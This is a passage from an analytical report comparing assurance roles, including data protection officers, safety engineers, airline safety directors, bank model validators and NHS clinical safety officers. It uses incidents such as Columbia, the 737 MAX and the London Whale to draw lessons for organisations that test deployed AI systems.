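The sociologist Lauren Edelman reached a darker conclusion about a similar situation, US employers' response to civil rights law. The law banned discrimination at work but left it unclear what an employer had to do to comply. Employers responded with equal opportunity offices, written policies and complaint procedures. In *Working Law* (2016), Edelman argued that many of these were symbolic, displaying a commitment to the law whether or not they reduced discrimination. Judges then came to accept them as evidence that an employer had acted fairly, so employers helped to decide what the law required of them.

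Ari Waldman, a law professor, applied this argument to privacy in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020). Waldman argues that companies appoint officers, fill in impact assessments and keep records, and that completing the paperwork becomes the goal instead of protecting privacy. Waldman's earlier article, *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), replied directly to Bamberger and Mulligan. It drew on interviews with engineers and others who design technology products, and found that they barely considered privacy in their design work.

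Both sides accept that empty paperwork exists, but they disagree about its cause. Bamberger and Mulligan mostly blame detailed procedural rules. They quote RAND, a research organisation, which warned in a report that the EU's procedural rules risked producing "paper regulatory compliance". Edelman traces the problem to vague rules, which leave companies free to define compliance in a way that suits them.

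Some of the disagreement probably comes from who answered the questions. A head of privacy knows what the company has decided to do, while an engineer knows whether the decision changed the product. Neither group of studies measured whether customers' data was safer as a result.

### What European regulators found

The largest body of evidence on data protection officers (DPOs) appointed under the GDPR is a survey by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators. For its *2023 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2024), 25 regulators investigated the position of DPOs, most of them using a shared questionnaire. They contacted 61,962 organisations and DPOs and received 17,490 completed replies.

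The EDPB called the results "encouraging". Most respondents reported that officers had the skills they needed, received no instructions about their work and saw their advice followed fairly well. Few reported that an officer had been dismissed or penalised for doing the job, with the share ranging from zero to 4.35% depending on the country.

Most of the replies (86%) came from organisations rather than the officers themselves, and an employer that has punished its DPO is unlikely to tell the regulator. Only 12 organisations admitted failing to appoint a DPO they were required to have, and the EDPB itself thought the true number was higher.

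The less flattering answers are therefore more informative. In the median country, 46% of officers worked full time and 34% served more than one organisation. About 17% of respondents there said the officer took part in decisions about how to process personal data, which is the conflict of interest that the Court of Justice described. Officers most commonly reported to top management once or twice a year. In four countries, at least 30% of respondents said they did not expect the officer to report to top management at all, although Article 38 requires it.

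In the median country, 97% of respondents said the officer gave advice on the law, but only 70% said the officer monitored impact assessments, and in one country that figure was 31%. Some organisations may never have needed an assessment, but Edelman's theory would also predict this pattern, because it's easier to record that an officer gave advice than to find out whether anyone acted on it.

One regulator found an outside data protection officer who worked for both a company and its supplier. The company was supposed to check the supplier, so the officer had a duty to both sides. AI consultants who advise both deployers and model developers will have the same conflict of interest.

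On balance, the survey suggests these posts are not purely symbolic, since even a questionnaire that invited flattering answers would probably have turned up more complaints if officers had no influence. But it supports the milder criticism that the law was good at getting officers appointed and much less good at securing them time, access to top management or independence from the decisions they oversee. Enforcement was also uneven. Croatia's regulator started 417 enforcement actions as part of the exercise, while the Dutch regulator had never issued a decision solely about a DPO's position.

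Privacy offices spend part of their time reviewing suppliers. Organisations surveyed for the IAPP's *Privacy Governance Report 2024*, by Kanthasamy, Saniuk-Heinig and Fischer, completed an average of 638 privacy reviews of vendors in 2023, about 13% of the requests they handled. Very large companies probably pull up the average, but an office completing two or three reviews every working day cannot examine many products closely. A customer that concentrates on one important supplier can achieve more, as the Dutch government did with its privacy assessments of Microsoft.

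### How the forecasts went wrong

Before the GDPR took effect, the IAPP predicted how many data protection officers the law would require. Comparing its predictions with later counts is a useful test of how well people can forecast the size of an occupation, even when they can read the law.

| Date | Figure | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| April 2016 | At least 28,000 | Officers needed in Europe |
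| November 2016 | At least 75,000 | Officers needed worldwide |
| May 2019 | About 500,000 | European organisations with a registered officer |
| May 2023 | More than 700,000 | European organisations with a registered officer |

The IAPP based the first figure on official statistics about organisations that handle personal data, and described its assumptions as conservative. The IAPP's Sam Pfeifle and Rita Heimes produced the second, which extended the forecast to the rest of the world. *75,000 Data Protection Officers Needed By 2018 To Handle EU Law* (Peters, 2016) reports that two-thirds of those officers would be outside the EU, which leaves about 25,000 inside it.

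A year after the GDPR took effect, Caitlin Fennessy of the IAPP estimated that 500,000 European organisations had a registered DPO. The IAPP had found 376,306 in 12 countries and extrapolated to the others. It conceded that its forecast had been far too low.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the forecasts were for numbers of people and the counts are of organisations, which can share an officer. For 28,000 people to cover 500,000 organisations, each would have to serve 18 on average. If only about a third of officers are shared, as the regulators' survey suggests, each shared officer would need an average of around 50 clients. That is hard to believe, so the forecast was almost certainly too low even as a forecast of people.

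The most likely reason is the vague wording of Article 37. An organisation that is unsure whether it processes data on a "large scale" can make its office manager the data protection officer for very little money, and risks a fine if it appoints no one. Many small public bodies also had to appoint someone regardless of how much data they held. Germany kept a wider national rule, which in 2018 covered most companies with at least ten people who regularly processed personal data by computer.

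Other forecasts were too high. The Society for Computers and Law's notice *Article 29 Working Party Guidance on Data Protection Officers* (2016) mentions experts who expected nearly 100,000 new posts in the UK alone, and suggests that the regulators' guidelines pointed to fewer. Peters warned at the time that even 75,000 officers would not mean that many new job advertisements. This was a good prediction, because many organisations added the role to an existing job or shared an outside officer with others.

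Any forecast for AI assurance should therefore count appointments separately from full-time jobs. If a law required AI deployers to name a responsible person, and the duty was vague enough to frighten small organisations into naming one, the number of appointments could be enormous within a year even if few people had taken up AI assurance as an occupation.

The timing also suggests that DPOs spread in Europe mainly through coercion, the first of DiMaggio and Powell's three mechanisms. Some countries had DPOs before 2018, but imitation and shared training are unlikely to have produced several hundred thousand registrations so close to a legal deadline.

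### Smaller teams in 2026

In 2024, Kanthasamy and colleagues described growing privacy teams and rising budgets. But when ISACA, an association for IT auditors and people in related jobs, surveyed more than 1,800 privacy professionals for *State of Privacy 2026*, the median privacy team had five people, down from eight a year earlier. Half of the respondents expected their budget to shrink over the next 12 months, and only 22% expected it to grow.

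The survey is not conclusive, because the two years' respondents may have come from different kinds of organisation, and because ISACA, which sells a privacy certificate, benefits when employers think they are short of trained staff. Still, a fall from eight to five is large, and it came while many privacy teams were also taking on AI governance. It happened even though 56% of respondents in the same survey said their board gave privacy adequate priority.

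The GDPR gives a privacy team little protection from cuts of this kind. A company can reduce its team from eight people to one and still have a DPO on the register. Article 38 requires the company to provide the resources the officer needs, but to enforce this, a regulator would have to investigate that company and show that one person was not enough.

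## Safety engineers in factories and safety directors at airlines

Large American companies began to set up safety departments a century before the GDPR, mostly without being legally required to. They did so mainly because accidents had become expensive. Regulation led airlines to appoint safety directors much later, but airlines are the closer comparison for an AI deployer because they operate machines that another company designed.

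### The Triangle fire and the price of an accident

On 25 March 1911 a fire at the Triangle Shirtwaist Factory, a clothing factory in New York, killed 146 workers. A jury later acquitted the owners. According to *The Triangle Shirtwaist Factory Fire*, a history from the American Society of Safety Professionals (ASSP), thousands of people responded to the fire by demonstrating for better conditions, a commission investigated it, and New York had a new fire prevention law by October.

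The society dates from the same month, and EHS Today's *A Century of Safety with ASSE* puts its founding membership at 62. It was first called the United Association of Casualty Inspectors. Casualty inspectors examined workplaces for the insurers that covered accidents there, so the first people in the field to organise were outside inspectors. The society's name changed to refer to "safety engineers" in 1914 and "safety professionals" in 2018, a change that ASSP attributes to the evolution of the profession.

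Money probably created more of the safety jobs than the Triangle fire did, though the fire makes a good founding story. *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*, by the economic historian Mark Aldrich, does not mention the fire. Around 1900, an employer could usually defeat a claim by showing that the worker had accepted the risk, was partly at fault or had been hurt by a colleague's mistake. Families received payments for only about half of the workers killed on the job, and the average payment was about half a year's wages.

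New laws then made deaths and injuries more expensive for employers. After Congress limited the railroads' legal defences in 1908, a death that had cost a railroad perhaps $200 cost it $2,000. State compensation laws went further and made employers pay a fixed amount for every injury, whoever was at fault. The idea came from Germany, which had started the first such scheme in 1884. New York passed a law in 1910, but the state's highest court struck it down on 24 March 1911, the day before the fire. Forty-four other states passed compensation laws between 1911 and 1921.

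Large companies suddenly became interested in safety. They put guards on machines, required hard hats and set up safety departments run by engineers. In the steel industry, injuries fell from 44.1 per million hours worked in 1910–13 to 11.7 in 1937–39. Safety departments weren't the only cause, as Aldrich also points to lower staff turnover and the spread of electric power.

Small companies provide better evidence that cost was the cause. They paid about the same insurance premium however many workers they injured, and Aldrich found that the new laws had little effect on them. The comparison with large companies isn't perfect, because small companies were also less able to afford an engineer. But the same laws applied to both, and the large companies, which could save money by preventing accidents, were the ones that tried to.

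Most AI deployers are closer to the position of an employer in 1900. If a bank's AI assistant misquotes a fee, the customer bears the loss unless they notice and complain. Suppose, hypothetically, that the bank owed $50 for every wrong answer, and the customer didn't have to prove negligence. An assistant that made 12 errors per 1,000 conversations would cost the bank $600,000 per million conversations, and a few full-time testers would seem cheap by comparison. A rule like this would create assurance jobs without requiring them. But a bank that could insure against the payments at a flat premium would lose most of its incentive to reduce errors.

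### A certificate in America and a duty in Germany

The main American credential is the Certified Safety Professional (CSP), from a certification board founded in 1969. Candidates need a degree and several years of safety work, and they must pass an exam. Like the CISSP in information security, the CSP has value because employers ask for it, not because federal law requires it.

Injury rates in manufacturing rose by about a quarter during the 1960s, and in 1970 Congress created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). The Department of Labor's *The Job Safety Law of 1970* describes a hard legislative fight that started with President Johnson's failed attempt in 1968. OSHA sets standards, inspects workplaces and fines employers, but it does not generally require employers to have a safety specialist.

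For some dangerous tasks, OSHA requires a "competent person", defined as someone who can recognise the hazard and has the employer's authorisation to correct it promptly. On a building site with a deep trench, for example, this person must inspect the trench every day and get the workers out if there are signs it might collapse. The role requires no certificate, so a foreman can fill it and have more authority over a trench than a CISO has over a product launch.

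Germany's Occupational Safety Act of 1973 requires employers to appoint safety specialists in writing and sets minimum qualifications for them. Employers may use an outside service. The specialists report directly to the head of the site and take no instructions on how to apply their expertise, and employers may not penalise them for doing their job. These protections resemble those of a data protection officer, a post Germany created a few years later.

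The safety law is stronger than the GDPR in two respects. If the head of the site turns down a specialist's proposal, the specialist can take it to top management, which must give written reasons for a refusal and send a copy to the works council. When an organisation rejects a data protection officer's advice, European regulators only recommend that it record its reasons. The accident insurers' rules also require the specialist and the company doctor to spend a combined minimum of between half an hour and two and a half hours per employee per year, depending on the industry, while the GDPR sets no minimum time for data protection officers.

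Safety engineering in the United States has reached the third outcome described earlier, a recognised credential, and in Germany it has reached the fourth, a legal duty to appoint someone qualified. It is hard to tell whether the German system prevents more accidents, because the two countries count injuries differently and have different industries.

### The airline's director of safety

Unlike a factory, which can often redesign its own machinery, an airline cannot redesign an Airbus, so its safety staff have to work with what they can observe in service and what the manufacturer tells them.

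The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, certifies airlines as well as aircraft. Under a rule that dates from December 1995 (eCFR, *Management personnel required for operations conducted under part 121 of this chapter*), an airline must have a qualified, full-time director of safety, alongside directors of operations and maintenance, a chief pilot and a chief inspector. The airline must tell the FAA within ten days if any of these posts falls vacant. The FAA can approve a different set of posts if the airline shows it can operate just as safely.

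The director of safety needs relevant training, experience and expertise but no particular licence, whereas a director of maintenance must be a certificated mechanic. Under the rule, the airline defines the safety director's authority in its manual. The rule does not give the safety director a veto over flights.

Other people have that veto. Before a flight leaves, the captain and a licensed dispatcher must both believe it can be made safely, and after maintenance the aircraft needs a signed release or log entry. This leaves the director free to look for patterns across thousands of flights. An AI deployer could divide the work similarly, by letting a call-centre supervisor switch off a misbehaving assistant at once while the assurance staff work out the cause.

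Since 2015 the FAA has also required airlines to run a safety management system, a routine for finding hazards, judging the risk, choosing controls and checking that the controls work. The eCFR's *Safety Management Systems* (2025) requires airlines to apply this routine to new systems and to revisions of existing ones. Airlines must give employees a confidential way to report problems without fear of reprisal.

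Every such system needs an "accountable executive", who has the final say over the airline's operations, controls the money and staff they need, and is ultimately responsible for safety. The executive appoints managers to run the system but can't pass that responsibility to them. The New York CISO, by contrast, signs a compliance statement without necessarily controlling the security budget. FAA (2026) tells its inspectors that the system is not meant to be separate from the rest of the business. Airlines must still employ a full-time safety director, so the specialist job has survived even though responsibility for safety is spread across the company.

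### From one JetBlue flight to a worldwide order

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230 was cruising from Cancún to Newark when the nose of the Airbus A320 dropped without a command from the pilots. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, according to the official preliminary report reproduced in Adam Report's *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026). The crew diverted to Tampa.

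JetBlue's technicians used the flight data to trace the fault to one of the aircraft's two elevator and aileron computers, which move control surfaces on the tail and wings in response to the pilots' commands. They replaced the computer, ran the tests in the Airbus manual and found no further faults. AirlineGeeks' *A320’s Sudden Descent Linked to Faulty Computer* (2025) reported that the aircraft was carrying passengers again within a week.

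The airline also had to report the fault to the regulator. FAA's *Service difficulty reports* gives airlines 96 hours to report a long list of failures, and any other defect they think may endanger an aircraft. They can't withhold a report even if they don't yet have all the information. JetBlue's report, which AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* quotes, is a few lines of abbreviations. It names the faulty computer, describes the repair and declares the system fit for continued service.

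As far as the airline could tell, this was true. The deeper problem was in the design of the software, which JetBlue could not examine. Investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) sent the aircraft's computers to Thales, the French company that made them, and watched Thales examine them. Airbus reviewed the design of the flight controls and concluded that a recent software version, L104, was vulnerable to intense solar radiation, which can corrupt data in a computer's memory.

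On 28 November, 29 days after the flight, Airbus sent an alert to operators. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which is responsible for Airbus designs, issued an emergency airworthiness directive the same day, and the FAA followed within hours. The directive, a legally binding order to correct an unsafe aircraft, required airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight, though they could make a few flights without passengers to get the aircraft to a workshop. For most aircraft, the fix was to go back to the previous software.

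FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimates that about 550 American aircraft might need the work, at three hours of labour each. About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected worldwide, but Airbus soon said that fewer than 100 still had to be modified, according to FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue*. Operators had good reason to act quickly. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which later replaced the emergency order, explains that nobody may operate an affected aircraft except as the directive requires.

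The exact cause is still uncertain. French investigators noted early on that the drop probably happened as control switched from one computer to the other. In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, the software safety engineer Dewi Daniels (2026) suspects that the update added a function that the aircraft's other computers did not cross-check, but he calls this a guess. Three passengers have since sued JetBlue, Airbus and Thales, alleging that JetBlue already knew about problems with these computers (AirlineGeeks, *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*). If they are right, JetBlue's safety staff missed a pattern or failed to act on it.

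Even so, one customer's problem led to a correction for every customer, regardless of how much that customer spent with Airbus. JPMorganChase's letter to its suppliers could not do that. JetBlue contributed evidence, Airbus and Thales had access to the design, and the regulators had the power to ground aircraft. If any of these had been missing, the fault might have stayed in service until a worse incident. Incident reporting for AI is much less developed, so a bank that finds a dangerous error in a model may have nobody to tell except the developer.

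The old software was still available, which also helped. An organisation that rents an AI model can return to the previous version only while the developer keeps offering it.

### Columbia and the safety staff who depended on the programme

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had hit the left wing during the launch 16 days earlier. NASA knew about the impact from launch film. Some of its engineers wanted images of the wing taken in orbit, but shuttle managers did not try to get them.

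The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA's culture had as much to do with the disaster as the foam that struck the shuttle's wing. It also criticised the safety staff. They depended on the shuttle programme for money, and the programme's managers decided how much safety work to buy. Safety representatives attended the meetings about the foam but were passive, and they did not give worried engineers another way to reach senior management. Managers also in effect asked the engineers to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when normally someone had to show that it was safe.

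After the Challenger disaster in 1986, a presidential commission called for a NASA safety office with authority across the agency. NASA created one at its headquarters but did not give it direct control of the safety staff in the shuttle programme. The Columbia investigators later recommended giving the office that control and its own funding. They also recommended a separate technical authority that would have no responsibility for cost or schedule and would alone be able to waive technical requirements.

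NASA had far better access to the shuttle's design than any bank has to a rented model, so lack of information about the machine does not explain the silence. The safety staff were checking the decisions of people who paid for their work. The conflict-of-interest test from the X-FAB case would not have caught this problem, because the staff were not checking their own decisions. An AI deployer could copy every protection of a data protection officer and still make the same mistake by funding its testers from the budget of the department that wants to launch the assistant.

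Nobody can know whether better-funded safety staff would have saved Columbia's crew. Independence makes it easier for staff to object once they recognise a danger, but they might have accepted the same reassurances about foam, which had hit shuttles many times without destroying one.

### The software that Boeing left out of the manual

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes were nearly the opposite case. Lion Air flight 610 crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both, software called MCAS (Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System) repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high.

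Airlines did not know that MCAS existed. In 2016 Boeing asked the FAA to let it leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed without understanding how powerful the final version was. Even a fully independent, well-funded and highly qualified safety director at an airline might not have asked about MCAS, because nothing in the airline's documents gave them a reason to.

Lion Air had its own failures. The day before the crash, other pilots flying the same aircraft had met the same malfunction and recovered by switching off the motor that moved the tail. Their written report omitted important details, and the airline put the aircraft back into service. A fuller report might have kept it on the ground, but it would have described only the symptoms, because the pilots had never heard of the system that caused them.

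Lion Air had also asked Boeing about simulator training for the MAX in 2017, and Boeing staff talked it out of the idea. Boeing had a strong commercial reason to avoid such training, because it had promised Southwest Airlines, a major customer, a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed it. Customers can therefore push a supplier to neglect safety when their buyers negotiate for low cost and their safety staff have no part in the contract. An AI deployer whose purchasing team demands a model that needs little testing could create a similar incentive.

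The FAA's directives did not make up for the missing information. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for handling an erroneous sensor reading to the manual, but the order did not name MCAS. Boeing told airlines about the software a few days later. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, without a software fix, the MAX fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix, and grounded it only after the second crash.

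The A320 case went better partly because Airbus found the weakness and told its customers. The MAX case shows how much a regulator's power to ground aircraft depends on what the manufacturer discloses and on whether the regulator is willing to act.

In 2020 Congress tightened the rules on what manufacturers must disclose. In 2024 the FAA extended its requirement for safety management systems, which are formal systems for managing hazards, to companies that design and build aircraft. Existing manufacturers have until May 2027 to comply. Airlines had faced the same kind of requirement since 2015, about a decade before the manufacturers that supply them.

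The newer rule also connects airlines and manufacturers. Under the eCFR text, a company that identifies a hazard must notify any other company that contributes to the safety of its products or services and could address the hazard. The recipient's system must include a process for investigating such warnings. An airline can therefore report a problem to an American manufacturer and expect an investigation, and the manufacturer must also send warnings to the airline.

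This might not have exposed MCAS, because the duty covers only hazards that a company has identified. Boeing had assumed that pilots would treat an MCAS failure as a familiar fault and correct it within seconds, although one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012.

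## Bank model validators and hospital clinical safety officers

Model validators in banks and clinical safety officers in England's National Health Service (NHS) are supposed to look for faults before anyone relies on a system, even one that another company built, whereas an airline's safety director usually learns of a design fault once the aircraft is in service. US regulators used to give bank validators strong backing, but this year they weakened it and left generative AI out of their guidance. The NHS standards do cover generative AI, but hospitals have no record of following them for most of their software.

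### What counts as a model

Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, to price securities and to estimate how much they could lose in a crisis. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) was the main American text on checking these models for fifteen years. It was issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after its Federal Reserve reference number. The OCC had issued guidance on validating models in 2000, but the 2011 version also covered how banks should build, use and govern them.

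Under this guidance, a model is a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. The inputs can be partly a matter of judgement, but the output must be quantitative. A credit score clearly qualifies. A customer assistant like Itaú's fits awkwardly, because it computes many probabilities but gives the customer a sentence. The regulators partly covered this gap in a footnote, where they told banks to control more qualitative tools rigorously too.

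A model can do harm because it is wrong or because the bank uses it for the wrong job. A score built from homeowners' records may be accurate for them but useless for students. Osterrieder suggests in the lecture slides *Model Risk Governance* that the most dangerous risk often comes from this kind of misuse. A deployer is well placed to catch it, since the supplier may not know how each customer uses the product.

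### Effective challenge

Validators check whether a model works as expected for its intended use. In general they should have no part in building or using it, and no stake in whether it passes. They examine the design, the assumptions and the data. Once the bank is using the model, they compare it with other models and look at how often staff override it. They also compare its predictions with what happened. If a model predicted that 3% of a group of borrowers would default and 6% did, the validators must work out whether the economy changed, the model was faulty or the bank was unlucky. Under the 2011 guidance, banks were expected to review every model at least once a year and to validate material changes before using them.

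The guiding principle was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. It depends on three conditions:

- **Incentives.** Validators have better incentives when they are separate from the developers and when their pay reflects the quality of their criticism.
- **Competence.** They need to understand both the mathematics and the business that uses the model.
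- **Influence.** This comes from explicit authority, rank and the support of senior managers.

These conditions are a better test of an assurance job than its title. Before the Columbia disaster, NASA's safety staff did not meet the conditions on incentives and influence, because the shuttle programme decided how much of their work to buy. Legal protections help with a data protection officer's incentives but do less for the officer's influence.

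The regulators also proposed judging validators' influence by whether there is a pattern of cases where their work led the bank to change a model or the way it used one. An AI deployer could count such cases too. If its testers have never delayed or altered a launch, either every system was good enough to launch as planned or the organisation is ignoring their findings.

Under the 2011 guidance, if validators found significant deficiencies in a model, the bank was supposed to forbid its use, or allow it only under very tight constraints, until the deficiencies were fixed. If they were too severe to fix, the bank was supposed to reject the model. Staff who controlled model risk were to have the authority to restrict a model's use, which is more authority than the GDPR gives a data protection officer or New York's rule gives a CISO.

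### The London Whale

This arrangement failed at JPMorganChase within a year. In January 2012 the bank's investment office exceeded its limit for value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. The office then introduced a new model that cut the estimate by about half, and the bank's validators approved it. The office's trades, which earned one of its London traders the nickname "the London Whale", went on to lose about $6 billion.

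Osterrieder presents this as a case of traders changing a model to report less risk. The bank's own investigation, published in January 2013, found that the new model relied on spreadsheets that staff updated by hand, and that one formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average. It also found some evidence that the validators had hurried their review under pressure from the investment office and overlooked problems they might otherwise have acted on. The validators didn't work for the traders, but they lacked the influence to make them wait.

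One failure is weak evidence of how well validation works in general. Banks rarely publish validation reports, examiners' findings are confidential, and a bad model that a validator rejects never makes the news. The public record probably makes validators look worse than they are, but it doesn't contain good evidence that they prevent losses.

### Checking a model the bank cannot open

The 2011 guidance applied to models that banks bought as well as those they built. Banks were to require suppliers to provide evidence of the product's design and purpose, test results, and a clear account of its limitations. They were also to expect suppliers to keep monitoring the product and share the results.

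The regulators accepted that suppliers might refuse to show their code. In that case the bank had to rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking, neither of which requires the code. In sensitivity analysis, validators change the inputs slightly and see how much the output changes. In benchmarking, they compare the output with another model's. For example, a bank that has bought a credit-scoring model could raise the recorded income of 1,000 past applicants by 1% and look for scores that jump or fall sharply. It could then run the same applicants through a rival model and investigate the cases where the two disagree most.

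Both methods would work on a rented AI model. The bank's staff could ask about the same repayment fee in twenty wordings, ask a second developer's model the same questions, and check all the answers against the bank's fee table. Comparing predictions with events would be harder, because a wrong answer doesn't show up in the bank's accounts the way a default does.

The regulators also wanted banks to keep as much knowledge of the product in-house as possible and to have a plan in case the supplier withdrew it. Few organisations that build on a rented AI model can be sure they have either.

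The guidance's main weakness is that it was addressed to banks, so a supplier could still decline to answer, and the bank's remedy was to buy a different product. But the guidance gave validators a useful argument, because they could tell a supplier that every other American bank had to ask the same questions.

### The 2026 revision

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), keeps effective challenge and still expects challengers to have expertise, independence and enough standing to bring about changes. Most of its differences from SR 11-7 give banks more freedom.

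| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Quantitative methods that produce estimates | Only complex ones, not simple arithmetic or fixed rules |
| Banks covered | No size threshold from the Federal Reserve or OCC | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Review | At least once a year | No fixed interval |
| Use before validation | When validation isn't feasible, with extra controls | Also when the business need is urgent, with extra controls |
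| Power to restrict a model | Risk-control staff should have it | Not mentioned |
| Bought models | Banks should require evidence from the supplier | Sound practice includes understanding the product |
| Generative AI | Not mentioned | Out of scope |

Validators may lose more from the regulators' new promise that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to comply with the guidance. Supervisory guidance is not law, but examiners could previously criticise a bank for falling short of it, and banks took that seriously. The Consumer Bankers Association (CBA, 2025) supported the principles but complained to the White House that supervisors applied them inconsistently. Regulators can still act if poorly managed model risk leads to a violation of the law or to unsafe practices.

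Much of a bank model validator's influence came from being able to tell a trading desk that examiners would ask about the model. That influence is now weaker. According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, warning that they could obstruct oversight of AI risks.

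The regulators excluded generative AI, and agentic AI that can take actions, on the grounds that both are "novel and rapidly evolving". That is a good reason not to write detailed rules, but it's a weak argument for exempting the systems from independent validation, which matters most when nobody has much experience of a technology. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that these tools are still subject to the general expectations for banks' risk management and governance. But those expectations don't include a specialist whose job is to test the system and who may restrict it.

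The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) said the federal agencies would soon ask the public for information about banks' use of AI. In July the request was still only planned, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). But examiners had already begun asking about AI in routine examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, received a set of questions, document requests and risk tiers in September. Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026) reports that state attorneys general want Congress to take the opposite approach to the federal agencies.

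On 4 November, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework to help examiners evaluate generative and agentic AI. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's new term for AI in general.) In the framework, the OCC (2026) suggests that banks base their controls on the consequences of a failure, not the sophistication of the technology. By this reasoning, a simple program that can start payments may need stricter checks than an advanced model that only drafts internal memos. The OCC also says riskier uses "may warrant" more independent validation.

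Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the framework creates no new expectations or enforceable standards for banks. Someone testing an AI assistant at an American bank can borrow a well-developed method from the model validators, but will therefore have to get their authority from the bank.

### A pair of standards in the NHS

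The English NHS has two linked standards for the safety of its software. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer, and DCB0160 to the organisation that deploys the product, such as a hospital trust. They date from 2009 and their current versions from 2018, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. They cover any product that provides electronic information for health or social care, so they apply to a tool that writes text as well as to one that calculates a dose.

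Under each standard, the organisation must appoint a clinical safety officer, keep a hazard log and write a safety case. The officer must be a clinician with current professional registration and experience of managing clinical risk, according to the consultancy Safehand's *What is DCB 0160?*. The officer must also be trained in the work. According to NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?*, the officer may run workshops to identify hazards, judge the evidence that they have been dealt with, and write or review the documents.

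A hazard log lists the ways a product could hurt a patient, with the causes of each hazard, the measures that control it and the risk that remains. A safety case is an argument, based on the hazard log and other evidence, that the product is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*, a study protocol, traces safety cases to the nuclear industry and distinguishes them from approaches that assume a product is safe if it meets certain technical standards. Whoever writes a safety case has to show that people have understood the relevant risks and dealt with them.

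A manufacturer can use one safety case for all its customers, but every organisation that deploys the product needs its own. This division of work is sensible because the manufacturer knows how the product works, while the hospital knows how tired its doctors are and which other systems the product has to connect to.

The requirement that the safety officer be a registered clinician is also unusual. A nurse or doctor who endangers patients can lose the right to practise, whoever employs them. Safety officers already have a licence and a code of ethics from an older profession. This may help with the problem Wilensky raised, that employees of large organisations can lose sight of the people they are supposed to serve.

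### From the maker's hazard log to the clinic

An AI note-taking tool, or ambient scribe, transcribes a consultation and drafts a summary for the patient's record. NHS England first published guidance on these tools in April 2025, according to HTN's *Ambient voice technology guidance launched by NHSE to support adoption* (2025). The current version, NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, lists missing information among the hazards.

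Suppose a patient mentions that penicillin gives her a rash, and the tool leaves this out of the summary. Months later, another doctor reads the record and prescribes penicillin. The table uses invented entries to show how this hazard might appear in the two hazard logs. Ratings run from 1 (acceptable) to 5 (unacceptable), depending on how severe and how likely the harm is.

| Entry | Maker's log | Hospital's log |
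|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Summary omits an allergy | Summary omits an allergy |
| Causes | Background noise, unfamiliar accents, errors in summarising | Noisy clinic, many patients with English as a second language, doctors who approve notes without reading them |
| Rating before controls | 4 | 3 |
| Controls | Show the transcript next to the summary; save nothing until the user approves it | Train doctors; make them enter allergies separately; check a sample of notes every month |
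| Rating after controls | 3 | 2 |

The maker's clinical safety officer completes the first hazard log and a safety case before the product goes on sale. The buying rules in NHS England's *Clinical Safety* require the supplier to provide its risk management plan, safety case report and hazard log, which must be good enough for the deploying organisation to make its own informed assessment.

Some of the maker's controls are instructions to the hospital that the maker can't enforce, such as having doctors read a summary before approving it. Concentric, which makes an app that records patients' consent to treatment, includes a section for these controls in its *DCB0160 Clinical Safety Case Report addendum template*. The hospital can fill it in by filtering Concentric's hazard log for the controls the hospital is responsible for.

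The hospital's officer next brings together doctors, IT staff and others to look for hazards that the maker could not have known about. They might also test the tool on 200 recorded consultations in which the patient mentions an allergy. If the tool omits the allergy from 6 summaries and the doctors reviewing them notice 4 of the omissions, the other 2, or 1% of the 200, would reach the record. At that rate, a department where patients mention 50 new allergies a week would fail to record about one every fortnight.

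The officer must then judge whether this is acceptable. It may be no worse than the notes doctors write themselves, which the hospital should check before it blames the tool. But an easy improvement is to have doctors enter allergies directly into the separate allergy list, so that the record no longer depends on the summary. Everyone relies on doctors to review the summaries, but in this example they missed a third of the errors, and they could easily miss more at the end of a long clinic.

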